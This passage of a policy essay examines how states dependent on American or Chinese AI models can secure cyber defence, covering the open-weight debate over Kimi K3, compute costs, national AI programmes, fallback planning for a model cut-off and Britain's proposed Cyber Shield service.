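The argument became a political fight that month, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Britain and the United States published their joint assessment four days before that deadline, but neither could have stopped a Chinese company from going ahead. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that parts of the administration were again considering ways to limit Chinese models. In 2025, officials had discussed four:

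- putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, which would cut off American access to them without a licence
- publishing a security warning to discourage American companies from using their models
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach
- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation had stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and Kimi K3 had made the others more nervous.

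#### The open letters

On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and companies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it asked officials to distinguish between a service run by a foreign company and a copy of a foreign model that an American company runs itself. That distinction is useful to any country that worries about being cut off by a supplier.

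A larger group followed two days later with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories acknowledge that nobody can control weights after their release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

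Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that many of the signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Companies that build products on other firms' models, such as Replit, want cheaper models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted by The Decoder, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power. That seems right about the motives, but companies with a commercial interest can still be right that relying on one supplier is riskier than relying on ten.

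#### The closed developers' case

The closed developers had a commercial interest in the debate because open-weight models compete with their products. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly and get the best tools to cyber defenders, and said that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness. A few days later, OpenAI and Google signed the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that this left Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined to sign.

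Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese models, because those who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He accepted that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and stop Chinese firms from copying American models through large-scale distillation.

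Amodei's main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Software is a better case for openness, because a maintainer can publish a fix within days and everyone can copy it. This advantage shrinks when maintainers are slow to fix flaws or users are slow to install the fixes, and both are common.

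Open weights therefore help some organisations and hurt others. Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to use a downloaded model within hours. A hospital with one technician gains little from being able to download the same model, but criminals can use it to attack the hospital. Keeping models closed would not solve this problem, because attackers also use illegally resold access to closed models. Still, the sudden release of a much stronger open model would probably make such a hospital less safe for some months, while also making it less dependent on American firms.

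The hospital may also be unable to run the best open model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. Most users would rent access from a hosting company. They would then depend again on a supplier that can see what they do and cut them off, though many companies can host the same model and none of them owns it. Hosts can also log use and block obvious attacks, which restores some of the control a developer loses by publishing its weights.

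#### Limits from Washington and Beijing

The United States had not imposed the ban by the autumn. In late July the White House defended open models in general but accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The government's framework for reviewing new models explicitly does not restrict open models after release, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August. Lawfare had written that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that no Chinese open-weight developer had been added over distillation by mid-October, and describes a narrower response of procurement bans and technical defences against copying.

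China could also stop supplying open-weight models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, warned that its government might stop supporting them, and Fortune (2026) cites an analyst who saw early signs that officials were debating whether to keep foreigners from the most advanced ones. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October make a cutoff more plausible for models with strong cyber abilities.

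Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend keeping a model's weights and enough hardware to run them, instead of relying on a website or hosting service that may close. A stored model is a good backup for a few months. After a year it could still sort logs and review code, but attackers would have much newer models.

### What many suppliers can do now

The table sorts the main defensive tasks by whether independent parties can already do them well enough.

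| Task | Possible without a dominant supplier? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing website certificates | yes | several free suppliers use one open standard |
| Writing new code without memory errors | yes | the languages are free and need no continuing service |
| Distributing finished patches | yes | copies cost almost nothing |
| Finding common flaws and sorting logs | yes | open tools and open-weight models are good enough |
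| Writing and checking patches for shared code | partly | maintainers are short of time |
| Installing patches and removing intruders | partly | every organisation needs its own staff or contractor |
| Testing a well-kept network against the strongest attacks | no | only closed models have shown this ability |
| Spotting one attacker across thousands of clients | no | a few large companies have the records |
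| Tracing an attack that used a closed model | no | the model's owner has the records |

Open-weight models may soon pass today's hardest network tests, but closed models will probably be passing harder ones by then. Defenders who use better open models will still lack the records that Microsoft or Anthropic holds. Information-sharing bodies can spread some of that knowledge if the companies keep contributing.

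The tasks marked "partly" need people more than models. Suppose 20 hospitals want someone to watch their networks day and night. Filling one seat around the clock takes about five analysts. If each analyst costs $100,000 a year, a hospital would pay $500,000 a year on its own, or $25,000 if all 20 split the cost. Voluntary contributions would probably fail, as they do in Konrad and Skaperdas's village, so the group would have to charge a fee and drop members who didn't pay.

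A group that can drop a member for not paying can also threaten to drop one for other reasons, which is a small version of the problem the hospitals were trying to avoid. The risk is much smaller when the members own the service, set its rules together and can hire another team of analysts.

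## Can dependent states secure their own supply?

A government can fund shared defence through taxes, so it does not need voluntary contributions from hospitals. It can also buy hardware, train analysts and bargain with Washington. But almost no country outside the United States and China has the computing power to build a frontier model, and the cost of trying to build one rises every year.

### The cost of catching up

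The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI, according to June 2025 data in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Center for a New American Security's index of government projects. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on newer customs records, suggests a slightly lower share, estimating that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American lead is growing. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States acquired 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026.

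Having a data centre on its territory does not necessarily give a government control of it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare where AI supply companies have their headquarters with where they produce. Vietnam, for example, hosts four kinds of activity in the supply chain, but its own firms take part in only one. They warn that neither the location of a company's headquarters nor that of its production is enough to establish government control.

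The cost of training a frontier model is rising 3.5-fold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, a state that can just afford a frontier training run today would need about 12 times as much money for one in two years. An earlier Epoch AI study projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Matching an old model gets cheaper almost as quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. Epoch AI finds that chips also deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. Together, these trends divide the cost by

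2^(12/8) × 1.49 ≈ 4.2

every year. A model that cost $1 billion to train would then cost about $240 million to match a year later, and $56 million after two years. Actual savings may be smaller. Woodward and Rogoyski's own example is a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 and would cost single-digit millions in 2026. Still, a determined state can afford to build a model that is a year or two old.

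South Korea shows how far a dependent state can go towards supplying its own AI. A group led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, an open-weight model with 519 billion parameters, in about 73 days on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips. The largest known AI data centre has roughly a thousand times the computing capacity of those chips.

### What national programmes control

By mid-2026, 67 countries had government-backed projects to reduce their dependence on foreign AI, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects in its index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so about half of the infrastructure and model projects involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects.

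The table compares three programmes, using details from CNAS and from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Programme | Main projects | What it controls | What it still imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | four or five large data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each | where the machines are and which law applies | the chips |
| Japan | selected models and compute as a fallback | the fallback models | chips and other parts from global suppliers |
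| India | Indian-language models for health and education | how public services use the models | chips and some of the money |

CNAS concludes that a national data centre only moves a country's dependence from American cloud companies to American chips. This still helps with cyber defence, because chips already in Munich will keep working for years.

Japan's approach best fits the threat of a sudden cut-off, because a fallback does not have to match the frontier. The EU's plan is far more ambitious, with a target of €200 billion in investment. But each of its data centres would have less than a fifth as many chips as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and European industry pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry.

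CNAS found that the models countries train from scratch all lag far behind the frontier. Some are still good enough for particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version did so better than one of Meta's models. But success at translation doesn't show that a model could find an intruder.

### Options and what they protect against

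A dependent state has to prepare for several kinds of cut-off. A foreign government may order a hosted model switched off, as happened in June 2026. The supplier may go bankrupt or drop the state as a customer. Chip sales may stop, or developers may stop publishing new open-weight models. Even if the service keeps running, the supplier can hand the state's data to the supplier's home government.

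Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mixture of measures, since none deals with every danger. They give rough costs for some of them.

| Measure | Estimated cost | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run open-weight or licensed models on domestic hardware | tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | loss of a hosted model | the model becomes outdated |
| Control data and audit the systems that use it | modest, mainly legal work | foreign access to sensitive records | does not keep a model running |
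| Train staff and test models independently | tens of millions of dollars a year | trusting or buying the wrong model | skilled people may leave |
| Share regional computing centres | no estimate | loss of a hosted model, for states that cannot afford their own hardware | members may all need them at once |
| Negotiate access guarantees | no estimate | sudden or arbitrary government orders | the producer state may break its promise |
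| Improve basic security | no estimate | familiar attacks, whichever models are available | does little against new methods |

On a first estimate, the hardware to run a model such as Kimi K3 looks affordable. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends as a minimum for Kimi K3 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. Twenty such installations for a state's ministries and hospitals would cost $38 million to $64 million, plus staff and electricity.

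A state could get better software by licensing a closed model to run domestically, but it would need consent from the developer and probably from the US government. The developer would also have to trust the state to protect the weights from theft.

Regional centres save less on hardware than they appear to. Ten countries can share a fire engine because their fires rarely start on the same day. But the June order cut off every foreign country at once, so a shared centre needs enough chips to serve all its members at the same time. The savings come mainly from sharing specialists, buildings and testing.

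Access guarantees cost little to run but are hard to obtain. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies if access ends. Even 30 days' notice would be valuable, because much of a supplier's leverage comes from the time a client needs to switch. But Washington would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and it treated the events of June as an emergency. A promise to keep serving allied hospitals and cyber agencies while officials investigate would therefore be worth more than a general promise of notice.

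Allies may put little trust in such assurances, as Europe's decision to build Galileo shows. CNAS nonetheless urges Washington to make access to American AI more predictable, because uncertainty drives other countries to look for alternatives.

States with small budgets should fund basic security first. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that a pound spent on it almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent training models. Hakmeh (2026) finds in *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever* that most attacks on Europe still exploit old, familiar weaknesses. In Emerson's terms, a state with fewer of these weaknesses depends less on its protector.

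### A night without the model

In a hypothetical country of ten million people, the cyber agency rents an American model to sort alerts from 60 hospitals, review the code of government software and test the network that controls the power grid. The supplier then switches the model off on the US government's orders.

Local security companies that built products on the same model also lose access to it. Buying through a large cloud company does not prevent this. In June, customers of the cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else because the order bound the model's developer.

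The agency has a stored open-weight model about six months behind the frontier and practised switching to it last month. The table compares this agency with one that made no preparations.

| Task | With a tested fallback | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Installing published patches | continues | continues |
| Blocking known malware and stolen passwords | continues | continues |
| Sorting hospital alerts | resumes within hours, with more false alarms | staff read a small share by hand |
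| Analysing an intruder's malware | continues, less reliably | depends on a few specialists |
| Reviewing government code | slows sharply | mostly stops |
| Testing the power grid against the strongest attacks | stops | stops |

The fallback hardware also has less capacity than the service it replaces. The agency can sort hospital alerts first, because an intrusion in a hospital needs a response before morning, while most software can wait a few weeks for a review. If alerts make up 25% of the usual work and code review the other 75%, hardware that can handle 40% of the total can sort every alert and have 15% left for code. Four-fifths of the code review would then have to wait.

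Some users can recover from a cut-off without preparing for it. Thoughtworks describes how Dan Shipper's team, which had used Fable for nearly all its programming, switched to OpenAI's Codex within hours. The agency could try the same if the order covered only one company, but an order covering every American frontier model would cut off Codex too. Moving confidential hospital records to a new supplier also takes more care than moving a programming project.

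### Is an older model good enough?

Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing model "a floor, not parity". Whether the floor is high enough depends on who is attacking.

A hospital that runs GLM-5.3 has as good a model as criminals who run it, and has the advantage of knowing its own network. An intelligence service may have a much stronger model. Tabahriti (2026) reports that the NCSC's Richard Horne said in April that governments were increasingly behind the most damaging attacks on Britain. Ransomware remained the most common threat. An older model therefore protects better against the attacks that most hospitals face than against those that most worry a defence ministry.

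The state also has to replace its stored model regularly. If it got no new weights for a year, a model that started six months behind the best one would end up 18 months behind. On AISI's trend for task length, it could then handle tasks only about 7% as long as the best model could. Task length is a crude measure of defensive value, but it shows how quickly a one-off purchase loses value.

An older model would stay useful for longer if progress slowed. Woodward and Rogoyski considered this possibility in August, partly because models were still failing at many complete attacks, but they thought it unwise to rely on a slowdown. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's hardest network has since made a slowdown look less likely.

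Many organisations would gain even from an old model. In 2025 the NCSC expected a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. A clinic whose systems had fallen behind would be safer with a months-old model and someone to run it than with no model.

### Buying from both producer states

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and to keep an open-weight fallback. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an organisation's Chinese supplier is often also its fallback. Chinese models were largely absent from national AI projects before 2025, but CNAS now finds them in projects in Egypt, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

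This leaves a state less dependent than renting an American model would, but the state needs a new model every few months, and Beijing can stop the next release. Developers can also make their models less useful for defence, as Moonshot did when it filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro to hinder attackers.

China has used other forms of dependence as leverage. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* describes how China extended its export controls in 2025 on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. The rules required licences even for some foreign-made goods that contained traces of Chinese material. A state that turns to China because the United States is unpredictable should not expect China to be more reliable.

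China also cannot yet replace the United States as a source of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Most states that run a Chinese model will run it on American-designed chips.

Washington may also make dependent states choose between American and Chinese models. Its American AI Exports Program will promote complete packages of chips, models and applications, with government help on finance and licences. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) explains that these packages cannot contain Chinese open-weight models. A foreign "national champion" such as France's Mistral could be the lead supplier of models, but only in its home country and with special permission. Customers could still download a Chinese model separately.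 But GPPi worries that Washington might one day offer restricted models only to countries that buy American technology throughout. A state that kept a Chinese model as a backup could then lose access to the restricted American ones.

If a state has a 10% chance each year of losing its American supply and a 10% chance of losing its Chinese supply, its chance of losing both is 1% if the risks are unrelated. That rises to about 5% if half of each risk comes from the same cause, such as a war over Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so such a war would also make the state's hardware hard to replace.

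Buying from both sides is still worthwhile, because it protects a state in a dispute with either one. Open-weight models from South Korea, Switzerland or France would add a third source, though a weaker one for now.

### Acting together

Dependent states could also rely more on one another. According to the Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures*, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in early 2026 that middle powers must act together where it serves their interests. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws the same lesson from earlier cyber crises. The record supports relying on one another for emergency help, but not for independence from the United States.

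Estonia's case is the most encouraging. In 2007, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries with internet traffic for about three weeks. Response teams in Finland, Germany, Israel and Slovenia helped trace and block the traffic. None of these countries was a superpower, but the attack was technically simple.

Costa Rica received help from Spain and Israel, but also from the United States and Microsoft, after ransomware crippled its finance ministry in 2022 and the government declared a national emergency. Six EU countries prepared a joint response team for Ukraine just before the invasion that same year. Ukraine's fast recovery from Russian cyberattacks owed a great deal to major Western powers and companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, according to an interview in LSE's *How much should the UK worry about cyberattacks?*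 (2025).

None of these crises involved a protector withdrawing its service, so they offer little evidence on whether a group could bargain for access. Suppose ten states each bring an AI firm a profit of 5, and agree that all will leave if it cuts off one of them. The firm would then lose 50 instead of 5. But if leaving costs each state 40, the firm may doubt that the other nine would go. The threat is much more credible if each state has a good fallback and leaving costs it only 5. Joint bargaining therefore works best among states that have already prepared to manage without the firm.

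The threat would also have to matter to Washington. Dependent states that supply the US chip industry would have to agree to use their influence for one another, and the Netherlands may not want to risk the goodwill of its largest ally to protect another country's hospitals.

Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on safeguards against losing control of AI. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that such an agreement needs the support of the United States and China. Any rule on when a producer state may cut off its allies needs their support too. Middle powers can share response teams, test models together or store copies of one another's open-weight models without it.

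### Cyber Shield

Britain is also planning a public service that would defend other organisations with AI. In April 2026, when the NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, the government urged technology companies to help build such defences. The agency's blueprint, Cyber Shield, would combine "red" AI agents, which look for weaknesses as an attacker would, with "blue" agents, which defend the systems in real time.

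A service like this could reach the organisations that private suppliers serve worst. A rural clinic would not have to pass a vetting process or pay for an analyst, and funding the service through taxes would solve the free-riding problem. Voters and courts would also have some control over the supplier, whereas a British hospital has none over Anthropic or the White House.

The design carries two risks. If the agents all ran on one American model, a single order could weaken every protected organisation at once, so the service would need its own fallback. Britain has some hardware for this in its Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts, far too little to train a frontier model but enough to run existing ones. The second risk is that the service would collect a list of the weaknesses in Britain's hospitals and utilities, which spies would badly want to steal.

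Blue agents could also do damage themselves. Wrongly disconnecting a payroll laptop is a nuisance, but wrongly disconnecting a hospital ward's monitors may harm patients. Woodward and Rogoyski note that frontier AI tools remain unreliable and hard to build safely into working systems. The NCSC would have to decide which actions need a person's approval and keep enough staff on duty day and night to give it.

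### People or models

Some analysts think a state's ability to use AI matters more than whether it owns any. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* advises leaders to secure access to frontier AI and build strengths at home rather than try to own every model and data centre. The institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, an American cloud company that benefits when governments rent computing instead of owning it. But researchers with less obvious ties to suppliers have also found problems with national AI projects. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that many lack clear funding and technical expertise.

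The night without the model partly supports this view. The prepared agency did better because its staff had chosen a fallback, tested it and decided which work came first. A state that bought the same chips but trained no one would have left them idle. Good staff can also limit what any AI agent can reach, whoever owns the model, by giving it few permissions and watching what it does.

An ally's expertise can even give a producer state a reason to keep it connected. Britain's AISI tests American models and finds problems their developers want to know about, so Washington and the firms would lose something by shutting it out. British users still lost Fable 5 in June, along with everyone else. Although skilled staff cannot keep a foreign company's servers running, they can work out by morning which hospitals need the stored model first.
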